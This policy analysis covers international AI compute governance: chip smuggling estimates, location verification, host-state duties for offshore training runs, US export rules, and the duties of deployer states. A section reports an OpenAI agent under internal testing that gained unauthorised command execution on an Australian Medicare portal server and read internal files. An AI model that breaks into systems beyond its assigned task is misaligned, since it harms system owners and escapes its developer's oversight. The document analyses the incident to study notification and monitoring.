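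The case has moved slowly. Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025, a fourth person in April 2026 and four companies that July. In November they charged a fifth person and two more companies, which had allegedly bought 917 servers worth over $100 million from Aperia, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. The newest defendants are due back in court on 4 January 2027. Nearly two years after the first charges, five people and six companies are facing trial, and the police have so far frozen or seized about S$56 million in property and cash.

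A state can evidently act against diversion without a special chip law, which supports the claim that the duty is light. But a fraud charge requires a lie, so fraud law only works here if the seller has asked the buyer who the end user is. Enforcement also depends on evidence from abroad. Singapore said in November that American officials had given it limited information or assistance in its 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed.

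Singapore also shows why customs records alone are not enough. Customers there accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year the company reported in February 2025, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Yet products physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent, a Singaporean minister told parliament, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Companies in Singapore had ordered chips that would never pass through its customs. Many of those orders were surely legitimate, but a member's law would miss this trade unless it covered brokers who buy and resell chips abroad.

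### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025. It first added up the chips reported in indictments and news stories as diverted from legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false claims and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

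For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one probably handles, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000. The combined figure is 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method relies heavily on two cases, which together account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 chips. Allegations against employees of the server maker Supermicro account for 141,000 and Megaspeed for another 111,000, though the missing Megaspeed chips may not have gone to China. The detection rate is also mostly a guess, drawn partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI allows for anything between 10 and 80 per cent. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be a million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 125,000 at 80 per cent.

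An earlier estimate, in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) from the Washington think tank CNAS, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Epoch AI puts the central figure at 140,000. Part of the evidence was 132 listings found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities sellers claimed implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

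These estimates agree fairly well, but they are less independent than they seem. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the grey market from CNAS. Trade statistics offer a separate check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two countries record where goods come from. Most of that period came before Malaysia's permit rule, so the gap is weak evidence of whether the rule works.

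Searches for individual shipments find far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available records and thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be enough for nine of the 90-day runs, so a club can't assume that computing power is scarce outside its supervision. Most of the smuggled chips are in China, though, and would come under the club's supervision if China joined and registered them.

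### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification would let somebody check where a chip is without a visit. One method measures how quickly the chip answers a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip is at most

100 × t

kilometres away. If a trusted computer in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip could be in southern Malaysia but not in China. A slow answer proves nothing, because busy networks cause delays too. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key, since otherwise a different machine could reply on its behalf.

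Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool partly does this. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install a program on their servers that sends data to an Nvidia service. It works with the H100's generation of chips and the two after it, but only the two newer generations support cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine. The tool cannot switch a chip off. When it was still voluntary, Jacobs doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling, since an operator could decline to use it.

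On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. It also promised physical checks after delivery but disclosed no penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Epoch AI says 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. So far the tool covers a little over 100,000 processors, or roughly 0.5 to 1 per cent of that stock, depending on how many are newer and more powerful than the H100.

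A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make this a legal requirement. A House committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. That version did not require companies to build in tracking or a remote off switch, and it let the government accept existing business practices as security measures, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, but Congress had not yet passed that act. Exported chips would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), and inventory monitoring could mean little more than keeping a good register.

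Location checks could save a small state money by replacing some inspections, but not all, because older chips cannot provide the cryptographic proof and disconnected chips do not respond. Under the present design, the data go to an American company for use in audits by the American government. If club members wanted equal access, their secretariat would need to receive the data too.

### The duty that every state already has

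States have already accepted a duty like this for other goods. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It requires every UN member to have "appropriate effective" controls over weapons-related materials, including laws on export, transit, transhipment and re-export, checks on end users, and penalties. Malaysia's chip rule relies on its Strategic Trade Act, which it passed partly to comply with the resolution.

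The resolution makes no exception for poor states, so Chad has the same core duty as Germany. It recognises that some states may need help and invites others to provide it, and the word "appropriate" gives some leeway to a country with a small port and no weapons industry.

Compliance has been uneven. The resolution asked every state for a first report within six months. When the council's 1540 Committee completed a review in 2016, twelve years after the resolution, 176 of the 193 UN members had reported. Most of the other 17 were poor or small, and many were in Africa. The committee found that states had adopted more of the required measures over time but that large gaps remained. It recorded which laws and measures each state had in place, which is weak evidence of whether customs officers stop shipments in practice.

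The number of laws that members pass would be a poor measure of whether they are meeting the chip duty. Exempting low-capacity states would be risky, because a smuggler can use whichever port has the weakest controls. The United States and the other members of the Security Council were able to impose Resolution 1540, whereas a club can only offer states something in return for complying. If the members want a small state to do more than copy a model law, they should probably pay for the extra work.

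### How light the duty is

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports and investigates violations, had roughly 500 to 600 staff in the early 2020s. It covers thousands of kinds of goods from one of the world's largest exporters, so an office that handled only chips could be much smaller. The size of that office would depend mainly on the number of permits and sites.

A busy hub might receive 500 permit applications a year and have 40 large data centres. At two working days each, the applications would take 1,000 days. Inspecting each site twice a year would take 720 days if three people each spent three days on the visit and report. Two full-time officials to keep the register and compare it with customs data would add 440 days. At 220 working days per person a year, this work would require about ten people. Given the length of Singapore's investigation, the office might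 also need perhaps five investigators and lawyers, for a total of about fifteen. All these inputs are assumptions, but even an office twice that size would have only about thirty people.

Fifteen staff at $100,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year. A 1 per cent fee on a single $250 million order (10,000 chips at $25,000 each) would cover the office for more than a year. Skills may be harder to get than money. Inspectors have to recognise a server and read its serial numbers, which customs officers can learn fairly quickly. Tracing who really owns a buyer is slower work, and C4ADS found a network of owners behind Megaspeed.

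A state with no chip trade needs far less, but it should still have a contact point and a law that covers transit and brokers from the start. The club should ask for the law before the first large shipment, because smuggling routes can change faster than a parliament can pass a law. Customs should also have the power to hold a suspicious shipment while the contact point asks the exporting state about it. One official could serve as the contact point alongside other work. The state's other duties would begin when exporters reported shipments above an agreed number, say 1,000 chips in a year.

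The duty is heavier for a state whose economy depends on the trade. About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates. After the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, CIMB Bank calculated that the curbs could cut Malaysia's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. Most of that loss would come from American limits on who may buy or use the chips, and very little from permits and inspections. Still, a government that agrees to police chips will have trouble separating the permits and inspections from those limits.

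### Whose policy the duty enforces

Malaysia's rule applies to chips of US origin, so a Chinese chip of the same power could leave without that permit. This makes little sense if the aim is to prevent dangerous training runs. The US government also decides who may receive the chips, and it has often changed its position. It restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. It approved the more powerful H200 for China in January 2026, and by December Congress was close to blocking the next generation for at least 18 months. None of these decisions seems to have depended on whether the buyers tested their models.

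The American rule of 19 November 2026 strengthens the objection. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. Those recipients only have to file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American developer with an untested model can therefore get chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian hospital can. The rule covers Singapore even though it had signed the Call for Control and was prosecuting suspected smugglers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

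Malaysia's ministry says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies to take them into account. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that when parliament discussed a trade agreement with the United States that deals with aligning export controls, an opposition member asked whether Malaysia would have to follow American sanctions against China, Malaysia's largest trading partner.

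A club could address much of this by setting its own conditions. It could cover every chip above an agreed performance, whoever designed it, and allow sales to any buyer that registers its chips and accepts inspection. Chinese companies could then buy these chips if China joined, while any company that refused inspection would be excluded, even an American one. This rule would work with the same customs officers and registers as the present one.

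Guaranteeing members a supply of chips is harder. Nearly all the chips are American designs, so the United States would have to let the club's conditions limit its own export decisions, and it has shown no sign of wanting to. Unless it agreed, members could still track chips within their borders, but they could not promise one another a supply. Malaysia would then have to meet the club's conditions as well as American ones, though its access to chips would still depend only on the United States.

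## Controls on offshore training runs

A developer in Shanghai can train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre even if a register shows that every chip is where the exporter sent it. The developer rents the chips by the hour, sends its program and data over the internet and downloads the finished weights, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

An offshore training run may go unsupervised because the host state has authority over the data center and the home state has authority over the developer, so each government may leave supervision to the other. The run is otherwise no more dangerous than the same run at home. A club could ask host states to identify and report large runs. Reporting alone would probably be a light duty, but the host's burden also depends on what it must do once it knows about a run.

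### Reported cases in Southeast Asia

Offshore training for Chinese companies grew out of US export controls. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An October 2023 US rule forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether renting out the chips counted. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the chips therefore seemed free to rent them.

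Officials have confirmed investigations but have not so far confirmed any particular training run. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the unexplained gap in its chip count, as supplying Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The US Commerce Department says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. These inquiries are mainly about where the chips went and don't establish what anyone trained on them.

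The other cases come from the press. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal's reporting from autumn 2025, describes a deal worth about $100 million that gave INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. If each of these newer chips sustains 10^15 operations a second, the full set would need about 50 days to reach 10^25 operations and about 500 days to reach 10^26. INF Tech could therefore have trained a model in the EU's heaviest category, but probably not one at California's threshold. The article does not establish that it trained either.

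Telepolis also mentions reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in rented Southeast Asian data centres, but gives no scale. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This is one person's claim, and it does not establish whether the companies rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones at home.

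Singh also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to computing rented offshore could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The estimate covers all uses, including running finished models as well as training new ones.

All these cases involve Chinese companies, partly because American officials and journalists are looking for them. The cases are weak evidence of how often American or European developers train abroad. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were not yet online in September 2026, so it could not have housed a frontier run by then.

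### What a host state could require

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for governing AI through computing power. *What role can compute play in AI governance?*, a summary of their report from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists a chip registry, reports of the compute used in training, and workload monitoring that protects customers' privacy. A club could build on these ideas by giving host states six duties, the first of which applies before the data centre opens.

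The host would first require a licence for any data centre above an agreed capacity. The government could make the other duties conditions of the licence and withdraw it if the operator breached them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The ministry would learn from such disclosures what a site contains, but not who is using it.

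For that the host needs a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which obliges a computing provider to establish who its customer is and, for large jobs, what the job is for. Providers can do most of the sorting from their own bills. A customer who rents N chips for t seconds cannot perform more than

C_max = N × r_max × t

operations, where r_max is the chip's top speed, about 10^15 operations a second for an H100. A customer with 5,000 of these chips for 30 days can reach 1.3 × 10^25 at most, so with a threshold of 10^26 the provider need not ask about the job. A customer with 40,000 chips for 90 days could reach 3 × 10^26 and would have to explain. Only a few customers of any provider rent on that scale.

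Export controls already include know-your-customer (KYC) rules for computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US rule of January 2026 on selling H200-class chips to China, requires the recipient to check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Nvidia has tried a cruder limit, telling data-centre operators in November 2026 that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. A limit on market share can't replace knowledge of the largest jobs, because at a site with 100,000 chips it would leave 49,000 for Chinese customers, more than a frontier run needs.

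Under the next control, the provider tells the host government about any planned run above the threshold, and the host tells the developer's home state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* asks how governments can be sure that nobody carries out frontier runs without their knowledge and oversight. If notice were the only requirement, a host could inform the home state, get no reply and let the run go ahead. The home state should therefore have to confirm that it has accepted the developer's safety plans before the run can start.

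The host also has to let inspectors in. They would count chips, compare the provider's logs with its bills and check that a training run is roughly as large as the developer declared. They can do this without reading the developer's code or training data, which matters to a host that wants to keep its customers.

The sixth duty is to be able to stop a run. This is technically easy, because the provider can suspend the customer's account. The government needs a law that lets an official order the suspension within hours, and somebody on duty at night to receive a warning. But developers save copies of a partly trained model as they go, so the host may stop the training and still not recover the model. The host should therefore alert the home state and the other members at once.

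The number of states that owe these duties depends on the threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposals for international agreements favour thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, generally lower than those in national laws. At 10^24, about 320 of the older chips would be enough to reach the threshold in a 90-day run, and a well-equipped university would bring its country into the host category. A club that wants light duties for most members should probably keep the host threshold near 10^26 and accept that it will miss smaller runs. It will also have to lower the threshold as training methods improve. Some researchers want it revised every couple of months, far too often for most parliaments, so national laws should refer to a figure that the club publishes.

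### American rules for other countries' data centres

The United States has already tried to set conditions for foreign data centres. The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. According to ST&R's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while making chips and models available to companies and countries that accepted safety and security measures.

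The rule divided countries into three tiers. Companies in 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could get practically none. Most countries were in the middle tier, with a cap of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the US. Data-centre operators could get chips outside the cap if they met conditions on security, record-keeping and reporting.

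This was much like a club's bargain, except that one government wrote all the terms. It also grouped countries by status, and the groups fit poorly, since Switzerland and Kenya were in the same tier. A middle-tier country that put its 50,000 chips in one place could have hosted a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations.

The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule before anyone could tell whether it worked. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and that month the administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It did not formally remove the text until November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this eliminated the country tiers, the control on exporting model weights and the special authorisation for data centres.

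The Trump administration negotiated with Gulf governments one at a time. In May 2025 the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to guard against diversion. That November the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting conditions. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 35,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days. The published conditions protect American technology, but they don't require anyone to test the models trained on the chips.

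The next general rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Besides the licence requirement for chips going to five countries, described in the previous section, it has a part on renting that applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight's commentary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), adds that chips for the UAE also need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part.

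The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. At the sustained speed in the earlier examples, that many chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore very low for catching frontier training, and makes more sense as a way to deny China computing power in general.

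The rule imposes duties on companies similar to the host duties above. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A data centre that changes how it uses chips it already has needs a licence for the new use. Operators that served Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. An operator can avoid the requirement if the customer uses the chips only to recommend products or content, so somebody has to know what the customer is doing. Foreign data centres run by American companies get no exemption from this part of the rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

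The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that host countries, too, may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export system if they tolerate evasion. Their governments had no vote on the rule and are not promised chips for enforcing it.

For a safety club, the renting rule has the same defect as the licence requirement, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters rather than on what the company is training. A Norwegian developer could rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia for an untested frontier model without a licence if the model was not for a Chinese customer, but a Chinese medical company would need a licence to rent 1,000 chips to analyse X-rays. A club would instead base its rule on the size of the run and whether anyone had accepted its safety case.

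The legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale, the bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote use. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), but it had not become law when the bureau acted. The bureau now claims that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

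Two other bills were before Congress. Two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that it would go into the same defence act as the Chip Security Act.

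### Whether countries should oversee computing providers together

If one country tightens its rules, its data centres' customers may move elsewhere, which is a reason to agree on the rules internationally. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assessed nine areas of AI policy by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to laxer jurisdictions, uneven capacity to govern, and the need for compatible rules. It found strong benefits from international action on the oversight of computing providers, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content comes from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management. The benefits were lower or mixed for chip distribution, data privacy, data provenance and bias mitigation.

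All four factors apply to offshore training. A dangerous model can do harm far from the data centre, a developer can rent computing capacity elsewhere, hosts differ greatly in the quality of their regulators, and a provider with sites in ten countries would prefer a single reporting form. Chips differ in at least one respect, because a few countries control the supply and the United States can restrict exports without waiting for other countries to agree.

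This suggests that a club should spend more effort on computing providers than on chips, but the study does not prove it, because Dennis and colleagues offer a structured judgement about priorities and did not measure what cooperation achieved. Chip distribution is also a broader category than chip diversion, and the paper came out two years before Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips. The club will still need to put some effort into both, because a host that can't track its chips can't account for the training runs on them.

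### A developer, a host and a chip owner from three states

In a hypothetical case, a developer from state A wants to train a model in state B. A firm from state C rents space in a building owned by a local landlord, brings 40,000 of the older chips and sells computing time to the developer. The chips could reach 10^26 operations in about 72 days. All three states belong to the club.

| Duty | Who should carry it out | What can go wrong |
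|---|---|---|
| Licence for the site | B | B licenses the landlord, who has no control over the chips |
| Customer checks | C's firm, under B's law | C requires the same checks in another form |
| Report of the run | C's firm to B, and the developer to A | The two reports give different totals |
| Notice and reply | B to A, and A to B | A does not answer |
| Safety case and testing | A | A approves it without a proper check |
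| Inspection | B | C's firm keeps its customer records abroad |
| Order to stop | A or B | Each waits for the other, or one restarts what the other stopped |

The duplications do little harm. If the developer tells A that it plans 10^26 operations and C's firm tells B to expect 3 × 10^26, the secretariat has good reason to ask why the figures differ. It can give every run a number so that nobody counts it twice. The club should accept one set of customer checks in all member states, since a second set would add cost and bring little benefit.

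The gap in licensing is more serious. A rule that covers only landlords can miss the firm that brings the chips, as with Speedmatrix in Malaysia. B should therefore license both the building's owner and whoever controls the chips. C has a smaller role, but B may need its help because only C can easily compel the firm's head office to hand over records. The club should therefore oblige C to do so.

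Either A or B should be able to stop the run without the other's consent, but restarting it should require both. A mistaken stop would be expensive but tolerable. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the 40,000 chips bring in $1.9 million a day, so a three-day stop would cost about $6 million. The club could promise to compensate the firm for stops ordered in good faith, which would make a small host less afraid to order one.

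If the chips are American, the United States becomes a fourth state with some authority over the arrangement. If A is China, the arrangement needs a US licence whatever the club decides. If A is France, it may need one too, because the US rule also covers computing power used to train models for Chinese customers, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. C's firm would then have to learn about its customer's customers, which is more than most club duties would require.

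If A is not a member, it has promised nothing, so it may never reply to B's notice, and nobody is responsible for the safety case. B's responsible choices are to refuse the run or to make the developer submit to club-approved evaluators at the developer's expense. If B lets the run proceed without this evaluation, outsiders can use the club's chips without following its rules. Cases where A is not a member could be the most common ones as long as the United States and China stay outside the club.

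### What monitoring can miss

Power meters, chip counts and bills show that somebody is using a lot of computing power, but they reveal much less about the purpose. A customer's description of its job may be false or out of date, and a host may see only part of a run because data centres in several countries can share the work. The US rule deals with this by adding up "linked data centres". In a club, the secretariat would have to combine reports from different hosts, and the total would still omit any site that no government had declared.

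Even an accurate total can mislead if it is a poor proxy for what a rule is meant to control. An Institute for Law & AI study of rules that fail for this reason includes the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbade states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that the treaty did not cover, because it entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording only in 1979.

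As training methods improve, a compute threshold could fail in a similar way even if everyone acts in good faith. A host could check every run above the threshold, meet its obligations, and still miss an important run below it. Hosts should therefore also pass on credible warnings about smaller runs.

### How lightly a frontier-scale host is bound

The administrative burden is modest. A host with 200,000 of the older chips can fit about six 90-day frontier runs at a time, or 25 a year. If each run takes officials 60 working days, seven people can handle them, and five more can staff an emergency desk around the clock. Adding the 15 people estimated earlier for chip controls brings the total to 27. At $100,000 each, they would cost $2.7 million a year, while the chips alone would be worth about $5 billion. These figures are also assumptions, but the cost could be several times higher and still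 be small compared with the value of the chips.

The host government's commitments are demanding, and Malaysia or the UAE might find any of them harder to meet than paying for 27 officials. The government must be ready to halt a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps against the wishes of the tenant company's much more powerful home state. It must let foreign inspectors into commercial buildings. It must also turn away developers that no competent authority has checked, even when a neighbour outside the club would accept them.

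A state that hosts frontier-scale training runs takes on a developer state's baseline duty to be able to stop a run, and much of the work of registering models and handling incidents. If its tenant comes from outside the club, the host must also ensure that someone requires a safety case and an independent evaluation. Such a host can leave the technical judgement to borrowed evaluators, but its obligations are nearly the same as a developer state's. Only a host that limits itself to tenants supervised by another member has clearly lighter obligations.

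A state with no large data centres has few obligations beyond reporting new ones in advance. The others can wait until someone applies for a permit to build one.

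## Duties that remain for states that only deploy AI

A state that tracks its chips and hosts no large training runs still faces risks from frontier AI. People there can misuse a model trained abroad, remove the safeguards from an open-weight model or steal a copy of a model from a local server. An AI agent that a developer is testing in another country can break into a ministry's website. Controls on chips and training runs do little to prevent such incidents once a model exists.

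Another state is usually better placed to prevent harm from an AI system. But the state where the harm happens may be the first to notice it, or may have the only police who can act.

### Misuse of a released model

Suppose a gang in Kenya uses an American company's model to write programs that break into hospital networks. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can refuse the gang's requests and close its account, and the US government can order it to do so. A state that hosts the servers sees only that the company is renting chips. Kenya can arrest the gang, but to do that it needs a law against computer intrusion and police who answer requests from abroad.

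Deployer states can also reduce the harm from such attacks, mostly through ordinary computer security. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Australian government told its agencies they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* recommends fixing known flaws quickly, replacing or isolating old systems and preparing for incidents. Governments have good reason to do this for their own sake, so a club could recommend these measures rather than require them.

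Some harm comes from ordinary use. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection algorithms that were trained on data from high-income countries and misdiagnose patients across the Global South. These are not frontier models, but a frontier model that gives medical advice could fail in the same way. The hospital would learn that the diagnosis was wrong, but the developer might never know unless somebody reported it.

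### The OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

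The breach did little direct harm. The portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. But nobody in Australia could have prevented the breach by using AI more carefully, because OpenAI had not released the model. A club that gives rights only to users of a model would leave out states in Australia's position, even though the agent's actions affected them.

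OpenAI was best placed to prevent the breach by restricting the agent's internet access and watching what it did. The US government could have required those precautions. A host state would probably have seen nothing unusual in a few web requests from a data centre. The portal was an old system that Australia could have protected better, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* points out. The minister responsible has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

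It took 92 days for word of the breach to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

| Period | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (19 June to 12 August) | 54 | Closer monitoring by OpenAI, or detection by the Australian agency |
| From that record to OpenAI's email (12 August to 10 September) | 29 | A deadline for notifying the affected state |
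| From the email to the prime minister's office and the institute (10 to 19 September) | 9 | A contact point that passes warnings on |

OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The agency already had a round-the-clock cybersecurity centre, so it could have received the warning sooner without more staff if OpenAI had had the right address. The agency also needed a rule about whom to tell next.

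A three-day deadline for notice would have saved 26 days. A contact point that passed the warning on within a day would have saved another eight, leaving 58 of the 92 days. Nearly all of the remaining delay came before OpenAI had noticed the breach. Prompt notice therefore depends on a developer's duty to look for incidents as well as report them. OpenAI has promised more monitoring. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), OpenAI staff can now stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not.

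A notification deadline also needs a clear starting point. OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learnt it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). If the deadline ran only from when a company was certain of a breach, the company could delay notice by prolonging its investigation. The deadline should run from when the company has good reason to suspect a breach, and the company should state in its first notice what is still unclear.

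Early accounts will sometimes be wrong, so a club would need follow-up reports as well as fast initial ones. In September the deputy prime minister described the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites as entirely normal, but the documents released in November mention a failed attempt by the agent to get non-public data from one of them.

Faster notice would have helped even though the agent took nothing sensitive. Services Australia could have looked for the flaw in June or August, before somebody with worse intentions found it. It could also have saved server records that an agency might routinely delete after a few weeks.

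### Fine-tuning of open-weight models

OpenAI could at least stop its own agent, but the developer of an open-weight model has no account to close and cannot recall copies of the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for such irreversible releases among the gaps in British law.

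The developer state has the best chance to act, and it has it before publication. It can require tests in which evaluators fine-tune the model themselves and see what it will then do. A host state can do little afterwards because fine-tuning needs so little computing power. Training takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

operations, where a token is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^18 operations. That is about three hours of work for one of the older chips in the earlier examples, although the model would need several chips to fit in memory. A 10^26 training run is more than 20 million times larger, so a rule designed to catch that run will never catch the fine-tuning.

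Enforcement then falls to the state where the fine-tuner lives. Its police can stop a firm that sells a model without safeguards if someone reports it, but they are unlikely to find a person who removes safeguards privately.

How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated a lag of about a year in 2024, and an average of about three months in October 2025. Both estimates describe general benchmark performance and predate the models of 2026. A dangerous skill such as breaking into networks could spread faster or more slowly.

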